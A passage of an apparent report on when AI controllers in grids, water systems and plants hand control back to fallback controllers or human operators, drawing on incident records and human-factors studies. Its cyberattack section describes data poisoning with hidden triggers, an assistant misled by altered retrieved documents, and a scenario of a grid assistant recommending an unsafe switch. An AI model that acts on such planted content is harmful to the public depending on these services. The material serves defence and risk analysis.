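CISA and its partner agencies come closest to a published rule on when the AI must be off. They advise owners to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, and to keep a way to return every process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise owners to include the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety procedures and incident response plans. The agencies leave the thresholds and steps to each owner.

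### Bumpless transfer

Engineers call the matching in step 3 *bumpless transfer*. Suppose the AI has the cooling valve 62% open. The reactor is at 82°C and its target is 80°C. The fallback is a conventional controller that adds two terms:

valve opening = 2 × (temperature − target) + stored correction

The fallback sets the valve opening by adding the first term, which is 4 percentage points, to a stored correction that builds up over time to remove any lasting error. If the stored correction still has an old value of 41 points, the fallback calculates an opening of 45%. The valve then closes by 17 points at the moment of transfer, which reduces cooling when the reactor is already too hot.

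To prevent this, the control system sets the stored correction to 62 − 4 = 58 just before the switch. The fallback's first output is then 62%, so the valve doesn't move. If the correction grows by one point a minute for each degree of error and the temperature stays at 82°C, the valve will be 64% open a minute later.

In an emergency, matching can carry the AI's mistakes over to the fallback. If the AI had wrongly closed the valve to 30%, the fallback would start at 30% and correct the error only slowly. In that case the valve should move to a safe position as fast as the equipment allows. At two percentage points a second, it would get from 30% to 62% in 16 seconds. A pump or breaker that is either on or off has no intermediate position to match, so engineers have to decide in advance which state is safer.

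### If nobody acknowledges

The fallback should keep control while the system tries to reach someone else. For example, the system could sound a louder alarm after 30 seconds, call a supervisor after two minutes and begin moving the process to a safer condition after five. A plant could reduce its feed and eventually shut down, while a water utility could refill its tanks and hold fixed settings. A grid has to keep running, so a backup control centre would need to take over.

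The AI should not regain control just because nobody has answered, except in a process with no automatic fallback, like the column at Yokkaichi. There the AI may have to continue within tight limits until an operator takes over the valves or the safety system shuts the process down.

### Grids: energy emergency alerts

North American grids use three levels of energy emergency alert (EEA). At level 1, the grid operator is short of reserves. At level 2, it calls on customers who have agreed to use less power. At level 3, it is cutting off other customers or is about to.

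Each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply with demand in an area, must have an operating plan for these emergencies. The plan must assign responsibility for activating it and include steps for warning the regional reliability coordinator and requesting an alert. PJM (2026), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, circulated the current wording of these requirements to a committee in June. The requirements don't mention AI.

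The procedure faced its most severe test in Texas on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power plants and their gas supply. The grid operator was the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). NERC, which writes reliability standards for North American grids, reconstructs the night minute by minute in its *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*. In the table, reserves are generation and demand reductions that can respond quickly to a change in frequency. The last column is inference.

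| Alert | ERCOT's threshold | ERCOT's first action | Role of an AI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEA 1, 12:15 a.m. | Reserves below 2,300 MW | Called on 847 MW of contracted demand reductions | Could stay on, but without using up reserves |
| EEA 2, 1:07 a.m. | Reserves below 1,750 MW, or frequency stuck below 59.91 Hz | Called on further contracted reductions | Limited to actions an operator approves |
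| EEA 3, 1:20 a.m. | Reserves below 1,430 MW | Ordered local transmission operators to cut off 1,000 MW | Off, except for advice and small local tasks |

Local tasks are an exception because turning off hundreds of AI controllers at once could disturb a weakened grid. A controller that keeps voltage steady at one solar plant, for example, might do less harm if it stays on until its fallback is ready.

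ERCOT's grid is meant to run at 60 Hz. Power plants kept failing after the first order to cut off customers, and ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW of cuts at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50. A minute later, the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started nine-minute timers on relays at power plants. If the timers had run out, the relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, and the whole grid might have gone dark.

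The frequency fell to a low of 59.304 Hz at 1:54. ERCOT ordered 3,500 MW of further cuts at 1:55, and the frequency rose above 59.4 Hz within that minute. It had been below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds, so the timers had just over four and a half minutes left. Another order at 2:00 brought the total cuts to 10,500 MW, and the frequency passed 60 Hz two minutes later.

Other relays would have cut off about 5% of demand automatically at 59.3 Hz. The frequency came close enough to that level that some of these relays disconnected about 276 MW, but human operators ordered almost all of the cuts. The emergency developed just slowly enough for them to manage, with automatic devices as a backup.

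It also shows how an AI controller could have gone wrong. According to NERC, the unplanned generation outages were more than four times as large as in 2011, the previous largest event, so a model trained on past winters would have had nothing similar in its training data. The grid's response to lost generation was also changing quickly. When a plant producing 133 MW failed at 1:18, the frequency fell at 2.6 thousandths of a hertz per second for every 100 MW lost. Two minutes later, after a smaller failure, the rate was 4.35. A controller still using the earlier figure would have underestimated the rate of decline by about 40%.

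Orders also took time to work. Demand was 61,469 MW when ERCOT ordered the 3,000 MW of cuts at 1:50, and 61,590 MW four minutes later. An AI controller that treated an order as carried out once it was issued would have expected the frequency to recover too soon. If it ignored orders still in progress, it might have cut off more customers than necessary. Whoever takes over during such an emergency therefore needs a list of pending orders as well as the current readings.

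The lists of customers to disconnect also had faults. Transmission operators were supposed to leave at least 25% of demand connected to the automatic relays. When the cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening, some operators had to disconnect circuits reserved for the relays, leaving less demand for the relays to cut in a sudden collapse. Most of the gas facilities NERC surveyed were not on the lists of protected customers, so some of the cuts reduced the fuel supply to power plants. An AI controller following the same lists would have made the same mistakes faster.

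An advisory system could still have helped by tracking which circuits remained available to the relays. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents AI in this advisory role, making recommendations that help operators decide faster in critical moments. It describes possible uses and does not set out an emergency procedure.

Even an AI system that only gives advice needs working measurements. Disturbance reports reposted in Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021) list a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre in Travis County, which includes Austin, from 4:00 to 6:34 that afternoon. No customers lost power as a result. During that time, an AI system there might have had no reliable data, and operators taking over from it might have had no remote control.

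### Black start

If the timers had run out, ERCOT might have needed a *black start*, the restoration of a grid after a total blackout. A few generators can start without outside power, often using a diesel engine. They energise a line to a larger plant, which uses that power to run its pumps and fans. Operators then reconnect customers in small blocks so each step disturbs the frequency only slightly.

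Suppose 400 MW of generation is running after a blackout and operators reconnect no more than 5% of that, or 20 MW, of load at a time. A neighbourhood that normally uses 15 MW may draw 30 MW after hours without heating, because every heater may switch on at once. An AI controller trained on ordinary demand could miss this and cause a second blackout.

It is therefore reasonable to keep AI controllers off during a black start and let an advisory system suggest the order of steps, with a person approving each one. Autonomous control could resume area by area once the grid is back in its normal state, though this is also an inference.

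Black start units, the generators that start first after a blackout, may fail for the same reason as the other generators. According to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC Issue Critical Report on February 2021 Freeze*, the official investigators recommended further study of whether ERCOT's black start units would be available in cold weather.

### Water systems: manual operation

The power cuts in Texas also led to a water emergency. Water pressure fell as pipes burst and pumps lost power, and authorities ordered more than 14 million people to boil their water. NERC reports that the city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut electricity to its own pumping stations.

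US law requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to have an emergency response plan. A typical plan covers who is in charge, backup power, alternative supplies, warnings to customers and how to run equipment by hand. To cover an AI controller, the plan would need a page for each station that shows how to disconnect the AI, which fixed settings to use and who has to go there.

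The handover at a pumping station could go as follows:

1. The control room blocks new settings from the AI, and the local controller goes back to fixed start and stop levels.
2. If the local controller has failed too, a worker goes to the station and turns the pump's selector switch from "auto" to "hand".
3. The worker opens or closes valves slowly, because a sudden change in flow can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst them.
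4. The worker reads the tank level and pressure from gauges on site and reports them to the control room.
5. The control room records that the station is in manual control, so that nobody expects it to respond to remote commands.

In "hand" mode, the pump may run without protections that exist only in the local controller's software, such as a stop when the tank is full. Someone then has to stay at the station or return before the tank can overflow.

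This takes many more people than normal operation. Suppose a utility has 12 pumping stations, each needs a visit every two hours, and a visit takes 30 minutes including the drive. One worker can cover four stations, so three must be on the road at all times. With 12-hour shifts and one person in the control room, the utility needs eight people a day. If snow doubles the time for each visit, the utility needs 14. A utility that has cut staff because it uses an AI controller may therefore no longer have the people its emergency plan depends on.

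Chemical dosing needs a stricter rule because customers may not notice a mistake. If operators doubt a flow meter or a water-quality sensor, the AI should stop setting the dose. An operator can calculate a temporary dose by hand. For example, to add 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre at a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the dosing pump must deliver 1 kg an hour. Workers then take samples to check the result. Meanwhile, the AI could keep forecasting demand, and could keep choosing pumping times while tanks are well above their emergency reserve. These limits are also inference.

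### Plants: from alarm to emergency shutdown

In an industrial plant's procedure, the protections act in sequence, each more disruptive than the one before. In the reactor example, the alarm sounds at 90°C and the safety instrumented system stops the feed at 110°C.

| Step | What happens | Role of an AI controller |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The operator checks the temperature and the cooling flow | Limited: it may increase cooling but not reduce it |
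| Operator action | The operator opens the backup cooling line | Off; the fallback controls the main cooling valve |
| Automatic trip | The safety instrumented system stops the feed | Off, with its commands blocked |
| Emergency shutdown | Operators or automatic systems isolate the vessel, release pressure safely and stop connected units | Off until engineers approve a restart |

According to their developers, the Yokkaichi and Fadhili plants both kept protections that act regardless of the AI, which supports one part of this table. The limits at the alarm and operator steps are inferences. They are meant to stop the AI and the operator from working against each other, for example by one opening a cooling line while the other closes a valve.

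Blocking the AI still matters after a trip because it could respond to a falling temperature by reducing the cooling too soon, as in the earlier example of the added ingredient. Operators also need to choose a new starting position for the cooling valve before anyone resets the trip, since matching the AI's last command would restore a setting from before the emergency.

A plant can keep running after its AI is switched off. ISO/IEC advise care where a change of state has irreversible side effects, and give material processing and manufacturing as examples. A half-finished batch may solidify in the pipes if the process stops. If the AI is unreliable but the temperature is normal, the fallback should run the process while operators decide whether to shut it down.

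### Testing the fallback before deployment

A written procedure is weak evidence that a handover will work until people have used it. CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems with real hardware attached, and on live equipment only after that. The same stages would suit tests of the handover. Yokogawa and its customer planned how staff at Yokkaichi would respond to an AI malfunction, but they have not published the plan or the results of any drills.

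An owner could set a target, such as reaching stable operation without AI within 30 minutes, and limit the AI to giving advice until every crew has met it. Each drill would switch off the controller and the forecasts, alarm sorting and dashboards that use AI, since one fault could disable them all. Some drills should include a wrong sensor reading, a lost connection or an operator who doesn't answer. Observers would record how long the process was outside its limits and whether everyone knew who had control.

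A stricter test would require the site to run without AI for 72 hours, long enough to include nights, several shift changes and tired staff. At the water utility with 12 stations, the test would take 24 shifts of work in good weather and 42 in snow, so a manager would find out whether the utility has enough people.

Such a test is expensive and carries some risk, because the crew could cause an upset on live equipment. Owners can practise severe emergencies in a simulator and test the handover on the real process in calm conditions, although neither exercise fully reproduces a crisis. A drill before deployment tests operators who still run the process by hand every day, so the owner has to repeat it after the AI has run the process for a year or two, when manual skills may have faded.

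## Can human operators take over in time?

Operators can take over from a failed controller only if they have time to find out what is happening, which may take 15 minutes or more, so they can't take over in an emergency that lasts seconds. Automation also makes the task harder, because people who rarely run a process by hand lose practice and know less about its current state. Most laboratory experiments support this, but few have tested experienced operators, and recent experiments with AI advice did not test what happens when the AI fails.

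### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that a more advanced control system may depend more on its human operator. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people. Operators therefore still handle the rarest and hardest cases, but lose the routine work that used to prepare them.

One problem is that operators lose manual skills they don't use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

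Operators also lose their knowledge of the process unless they keep using it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same experience. The plant at Yokkaichi may face this problem. Its present staff set the valves by hand for years before the AI took over, but future recruits may rarely do so.

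Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act before getting that feel. In the earlier example of a city with three supply lines, the operators had only 20 minutes in total.

Human operators can't reliably monitor automation. Even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. They also can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more factors than they do.

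Bainbridge argued from earlier research and reported no experiment of her own. If she is right, people should perform worse after a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work.

### Experiments on awareness and takeover

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this on people making navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People kept more awareness when they had more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris think awareness fell mainly because people shifted from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

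Other researchers call the wider pattern the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), using a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which several of them published in 2014. For each experiment, the meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation between the degree of automation and the result, where +1 means the result always rose with more automation and −1 means it always fell.

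| Result | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These correlations show how consistent the direction of the effect was but not its size, so a plant's owner can't use them to estimate how many extra seconds an operator will need. Results also varied between experiments. Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), and the meta-analysis found almost no link in their data between the degree of automation and performance after a failure.

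The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 figure seems to rest on only two experiments, so it is weak evidence for a sharp boundary between the two types. But if the boundary is real, an advisory system that recommends a single action could reduce an operator's awareness even though the operator still carries out every step.

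Most of the 18 experiments used students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) instead tested experienced operators in a full simulator of a nuclear control room, using a computerised procedure system with different degrees of automation. More automation did not make the operators worse at handling a failure, and it improved their situation awareness as the researchers measured it.

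Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was a valve that didn't close, while the procedure system kept working. The awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The operators also rated it harder to stay involved as automation increased.

The experiment therefore shows that experienced crews can cope with a plant fault while their computer helps them, but it does not show that they can cope when the computer fails. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that laboratory results may not carry over to complex systems, which differ in kind from simple ones. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real control rooms.

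Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, also found that people reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted operation, and that their performance was most consistent at the highest level of automation. But operation can be disrupted without the automation failing, so these benefits may not hold when it does fail.

Researchers disagree about what counts as an automation failure. Skraaning and Jamieson studied several airline accidents to show how complicated such failures are in real work. An AI controller that hands back control because conditions are unfamiliar may not be faulty, but the operator still has to take over.

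### Operators with AI advice

Two recent experiments used the same simulated plant, which makes formaldehyde from methanol. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) divided 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, into four groups of 23. The first group had a conventional alarm system. The second had one that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had AI advice as well.

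Each participant had to deal with three faults. In the simplest, automatic pressure control failed and the participant had to adjust a nitrogen valve by hand. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. The participant could not repair it, but had to prevent a shutdown for 18 minutes, by which time a field worker was supposed to have fixed it. In both cases, the participant had to take over from conventional automation.

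Amazu and colleagues studied whether a plant's ordinary records could be used to predict that an operator was about to fail. They looked at reaction times, the displays and procedures operators opened, and the alarms they silenced or acknowledged. Some of these measures helped predict the outcome, and a plant could collect them without asking operators to wear eye trackers.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*, compared people with and without AI advice in a 47-person study. They report that the advice reduced perceived workload and improved situation awareness in the scenarios they tested. They also describe a nuclear experiment with 32 graduate students, in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%.

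These results suggest that AI can help people take over from a conventional controller. They provide little evidence about whether people can take over from the AI itself, because the failures were in the plant and the AI's advice remained available. Bainbridge describes a study in which a computer aid instead made performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer too.

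Abbas and colleagues propose that the AI should step in when it predicts that an operator is likely to fail. This would reverse the usual handback by moving control from a person to the AI during a crisis. It makes sense only if the AI is more reliable than the operator in those conditions, which the experiment did not test.

### From advice to dialogue

TenneT's GridOptions tool sends recommendations one way, from the software to the operator. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a dialogue between the two instead. They held two sessions in TenneT's control room in which operators explained their reasoning aloud, then designed a different form of dialogue for each timescale.

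| Timescale | What the operator does | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | Restricts the search, for example to one region, and chooses a plan | Quickly calculates options within those limits |
| Same day | Fixes the parts of a plan that look right and asks for alternatives to the rest | Recalculates and produces measures that operators can take in stages |
| Day ahead | Compares forecasts and looks for a plan that suits several of them | Tests whether a plan made for one forecast also works for another |

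Real-time dialogue could reduce the passivity that Endsley and Kiris blamed for the loss of awareness, because the operator has to think about the problem to steer the search. But each exchange takes time, so Koster and colleagues keep the dialogue short, with a time limit of under five minutes in their example. They present a design and did not measure whether dialogue makes operators faster or more accurate.

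Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, suggest a useful figure for such a dialogue, the *last time to decide*. It is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. In the three-line example, the remaining lines overheat after 20 minutes:

- If rerouting power takes 12 minutes, operators must decide within 8 minutes.
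- If disconnecting customers takes one minute, they can wait until minute 19.
- If the city's power plant needs 30 minutes to start, they had to decide ten minutes before the first line failed.

An operator who takes over at minute 10 has therefore already lost two of the three options. A display of these deadlines would show which decisions are still worth considering, but it wouldn't prevent overtrust. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who relies on the AI's recommendations and neglects to relieve an overloaded line by hand. They also say that how far humans can feasibly oversee such systems is still an open question.

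### How analysts estimate human error

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how likely a person is to fail at a task under given conditions. Idaho National Laboratory developed one widely used method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The method starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for diagnosing a problem and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then multiplies these figures by factors for available time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and the organisation of work.

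In the earlier reactor example, the AI hides a weakening cooling pump, and the operator then has 3 minutes and 20 seconds between the alarm and the automatic shutdown. Suppose an operator usually needs five minutes to work out what is wrong, and only seconds to open the backup cooling line. The time available is two-thirds of the time needed, which SPAR-H calls "barely adequate" and gives a factor of 10. High stress has a factor of 2. If everything else is normal, the probability of a wrong or late diagnosis is:

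0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2

Stress also doubles the probability of a wrong action, from 0.001 to 0.002, but this hardly changes the operator's total probability of failure. That total is about 0.2, twice the conventional figure of 0.1 used in the earlier risk calculation.

With several bad conditions, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction, in which *M* is the product of all the factors:

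probability = 0.01*M* / (0.01(*M* − 1) + 1)

| Conditions | *M* | Probability of failed diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 0.01 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress | 20 | 0.2 |
| The same, with a poor procedure (factor of 5) | 100 | 0.50 |
| The same, with an inexperienced operator (factor of 10) | 1,000 | 0.91 |

The last row shows how much loss of skill could matter, but SPAR-H has no factor for an experienced operator who has watched an AI controller for two years. An analyst has to decide whether to treat that person as experienced, inexperienced or something in between.

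Other judgements matter just as much. If a second analyst thinks that diagnosis usually takes three minutes instead of five, the time factor falls from 10 to 1 and the probability from 0.2 to 0.02. With 0.5 upsets a year and a safety instrumented system that fails once in 100 demands, the first analyst expects one accident every 1,000 years, and the second expects one every 10,000 years. Analysts' estimates for the same task sometimes differed by a factor of ten or more in international comparisons that used crews in a nuclear simulator at Halden, Norway.

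Amazu and colleagues add that these methods depend on expert judgement and produce their results before or after an event, so they can't show how an operator is coping during it. The NRC has run three large experiments with novices on common control-room tasks, partly to give analysts more data. Novices are easier to recruit in large numbers, but their error rates may not match those of trained crews.

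For an AI controller, the estimate is most useful for comparing designs. An owner can learn from it that a few extra minutes would help more than a slightly better procedure, but can't rely on 0.2 as an exact value in the expected-loss rule for choosing a controller.

### Ohio, 2003: no alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A US-Canadian task force traced its start to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators got no warning that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

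Three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected at 3:05, 3:32 and 3:41. Neighbouring companies phoned to report problems, but the operators did not begin to grasp how serious the situation was until after the third line failed. At 4:06 another major line disconnected, and no one could control the failures that followed. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before then could have prevented the wider blackout.

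The operators had an hour between the first line failure and the last chance to act, but spent more than half of it unaware of the emergency. That left them less than 25 minutes to understand a grid that had already lost three lines. Bainbridge estimated that people may need that long just to get a feel for a process that is running normally.

Returning control to the operator can fail in the same way if the signal to the operator depends on the computer that has failed. A separate device should therefore check that the AI and its alarm system are still working, and warn the operator if either stops. At FirstEnergy, technical staff knew about some of the computer trouble but did not make sure the operators knew their alarms had stopped.

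The accident can't show how people perform after years of AI control. These operators lacked information, but they had practice because they managed the grid every day and had not handed control to a machine.

### Milford Haven, 1994: too many alarms

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. About five hours later, 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that a valve had been stuck closed while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up behind it and overflowed into the flare system, which burns off waste gas.

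In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every two to three seconds. The system gave far too many of them a high priority. HSE also found that the displays gave no overview of the process, which made it hard to see that more material was entering part of the plant than leaving it.

The operators had five hours, but they spent much of that time on individual symptoms, and the alarms became least useful when the danger was greatest. A calculation based mainly on available time would still have given them an excellent chance of success. An AI controller should therefore hand over control before an alarm flood begins, with a short explanation of the main problem. If it had waited until the last 11 minutes in this case, nobody could have done the task.

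An AI system would have received the same false signal that the valve was open, and might have made the same mistake as the operators. The accident is therefore not evidence that an AI would have sorted the alarms and found the blocked valve.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025: no time

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. The European expert panel that investigated the blackout found in its October 2025 factual report that voltage rose too high and power plants disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage higher still. The first large loss of generation came at 12:32:57 p.m., and both grids had gone dark within 27 seconds.

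No operator could have diagnosed the problem and taken over in those 27 seconds. Automatic devices disconnected customers, but they could not save the grid. Cutting demand helps when frequency is falling, but it also reduces the load on power lines, which can raise the voltage further. A fast fallback controller is therefore useful only if engineers designed it for the type of emergency that occurs.

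Operators did have time to act earlier. Power and voltage had begun to swing back and forth about half an hour before the collapse, and again at 12:19. Operators calmed the swings, but some of their actions also raised the voltage. The situation was difficult even for people who were already in control, and someone who had just taken over from an AI controller would have been less likely to notice this side effect.

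The blackout is good evidence against relying on handing control back to operators in the final seconds, but it isn't evidence that an AI controller would have done better. It might have acted on the voltage sooner, or it might have calmed the swings in the same way and caused the same side effect. Once the grids were down, people again had hours to act, and operators had restored the Spanish transmission grid by about four the next morning.

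### Would training, alarms or more people help?

Simulator training can maintain skills that operators would otherwise lose to automation. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach a process's basic behaviour, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Operators can also practise a few actions, such as reducing the feed to a reactor, until they become automatic, which gives them time to think about the cause of a fault. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies and giving trainees faults that the instructor knows about but they don't.

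Operators can practise on the real process by running it manually for a short period in every shift, as Bainbridge suggested. If operators at Yokkaichi ran the column by hand for one hour in each 12-hour shift, the AI would control it for a twelfth less time, and a 40% steam saving would fall to about 37%. That small loss is worth accepting to maintain a skill that the plant's fallback depends on. But most of this practice would be in calm conditions, and an operator's mistake could cause an upset.

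Better alarms would have helped at Milford Haven. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset, and the refinery's operators received them at about 25 times that rate. But software that hides unimportant alarms can also hide an important one. Reducing the number of alarms would not have helped in Ohio, because the operators there received none.

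Earlier warning changes the estimate for the reactor more than any other remedy. If an alarm sounds when the cooling valve is 60% open, which in the earlier example was 20 minutes before the AI ran out of cooling capacity, the operator has 23 minutes and 20 seconds instead of 3 minutes and 20 seconds. The extra time lowers the probability of a failed diagnosis from 0.2 to 0.02, even if stress stays high. But earlier warning also produces more false alarms, which can teach people to ignore it.

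A larger crew helps less than it might seem, because people who look at the same display and talk to each other tend to make the same mistake. If each of two operators fails with probability 0.2 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.04. If the two are highly dependent, human reliability analysts often assume that once the first fails, the second fails with probability (1 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.6, so both fail with probability 0.12. A second operator is more useful with a separate job, such as checking gauges on site or questioning the first one's diagnosis.

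None of these measures makes a person fast enough for an emergency like the one in Spain and Portugal. Bainbridge concluded that failures that take only seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Grids already exist, but their owners can still refuse to install an AI controller whose safety depends on a person taking over within seconds.

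## What if the emergency is a cyberattack, or the AI itself is the cause?

During a cyberattack, the AI, the safety filter and the operators may all be relying on false readings, and the attacker may have silenced the alarm that should end AI control. In 2025 and 2026, attackers disrupted water and energy control systems in Poland and the United States, mostly by logging in to poorly protected conventional equipment. An AI system that exceeds its authority creates a similar problem without an intruder. In either case, an owner can disconnect the AI quickly only if the service can run without it.

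### Why an attack differs from a storm

Suppose a controller responds wrongly in 1% of conditions. A storm produces one of those conditions only by chance, but an attacker who finds one can try to recreate it in every attack. The 300 successfully handled emergencies that would support a failure probability below 0.01 are therefore weak evidence of how the controller would perform against an attacker.

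An attack can also defeat several layers of protection at once, as the jammed temperature sensor did in the earlier reactor example. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor jams, but past records are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, because attackers change their aims and methods.

### False readings

Suppose the water tank from the earlier examples is at 3 m with its pump off, and customers draw 0.2 cubic metres a second. An attacker makes the level sensor report a steady 3 m. The AI leaves the pump off, the safety filter calculates a margin of 76 cm, and the operator's screen shows no problem. After 6 minutes and 20 seconds, the true level falls to 2.24 m, the lowest level at which the pump can still be started in time. Two minutes later it drops below 2 m.

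Most of the triggers for a handback would not fire, because they use the same false reading, which makes the tank appear to be in its normal state, far from its limit and in familiar conditions. A comparison with the flow meter could expose the attack, since at the measured flow the level should be falling by 12 cm a minute. But an attacker who can also falsify the flow reading could hide the mismatch. The independent float switch would still open the reserve valve at 2.06 m, as long as the attacker cannot reach it.

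Attackers have already done something similar to conventional controllers. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with six other US agencies, describes attackers who changed the data on operators' screens and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the attackers kept the controller's ordinary functions but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits.

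Handing control to a person doesn't help if that person relies on the same falsified display. Someone has to read a gauge on site, or the control room needs a sensor that the attacker can't change. The European rule that defines an emergency as control-room tools being unavailable for 30 minutes may not help either, because a falsified display is still available.

An attacker can also fake the conditions that trigger a handback. If a utility switches to manual operation at every warning, the attacker could exhaust its staff with little effort.

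### Poisoned data and misleading documents

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and infrastructure security, describes attacks that begin before a utility switches its AI on. In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data. The model may then respond wrongly only when a particular trigger appears, so tests that don't contain the trigger won't reveal the problem. A safety filter can still block the wrong action because it doesn't depend on what the model learned, but it needs true readings.

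An attacker can also target a language-model assistant through the documents it retrieves to help answer questions, such as manuals, fault reports and suppliers' notices. If an attacker alters one of them, the assistant may repeat the false information in a confident, well-written answer or mistake text in the document for an instruction.

Employees can also give attackers an opening by using AI tools their employer hasn't approved. An engineer who pastes a network diagram into a public chatbot to solve a fault may reveal the grid's layout. An altered model or document source can also affect many utilities at once if they share it.

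### A grid assistant that recommends the wrong switch

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, illustrate their framework with a scenario in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. An attacker compromises one of the assistant's sources. During a stressful incident, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible, and a tired operator accepts it because it seems to follow procedure. The framework divides the resulting risk into five dimensions.

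| Dimension | In the scenario | Suggested defences |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | AI helps the attacker tailor the deception to the target | Faster detection, and testing against realistic attackers |
| Infiltration pathways | False information enters through a document source or model update | Checks on where data and models come from |
| Cross-system propagation | Other tools reuse the false information, and neighbouring systems come under strain | Maps of dependencies, and limits on autonomy |
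| Control authority | The operator lacks the time and information to question the advice | Limits on permitted actions, and a safe fallback |
| Response capacity | Diagnosis is slow because vendor and operator are unsure who is responsible | Trained staff and a plan for AI incidents |

In the city with three supply lines, the scenario could begin after a storm has brought down one line, leaving the other two carrying 450 MW each. A forged notice warns of a dangerous defect in equipment on one of these two lines, so the assistant recommends switching that line off. If the operator agrees, the last line has to carry 900 MW, its protection disconnects it within seconds, and the city loses power.

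Human approval would not have prevented this, because the operator and the assistant relied on the same notice. A conventional power-flow calculation probably would have, because it would have shown 900 MW on a line that can carry at most 500 MW. That check has to use a separate copy of the line limits that neither the assistant nor its document sources can change.

The framework's main strength is that it shows how the failure spread from one organisation to the next. A list of attack types would classify the forged notice as data poisoning or prompt injection, but wouldn't show why the operator accepted the advice or why recovery was slow. An owner can use the five dimensions as a checklist to find missing protections.

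The framework can't show how likely the scenario is or which defence would reduce the risk most. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 publications, kept 226 and sorted their contents using 50 questions. They assigned 157 sources to capability emergence and only 23 to cross-system propagation, counting some sources more than once. Those figures measure how much people have written about each subject, not how often it has happened. They acknowledge that the sorting involved judgement, that there is little evidence on AI failures spreading between sectors, and that fixed categories may hide risks that don't fit them.

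### Attacks on control systems in 2025 and 2026

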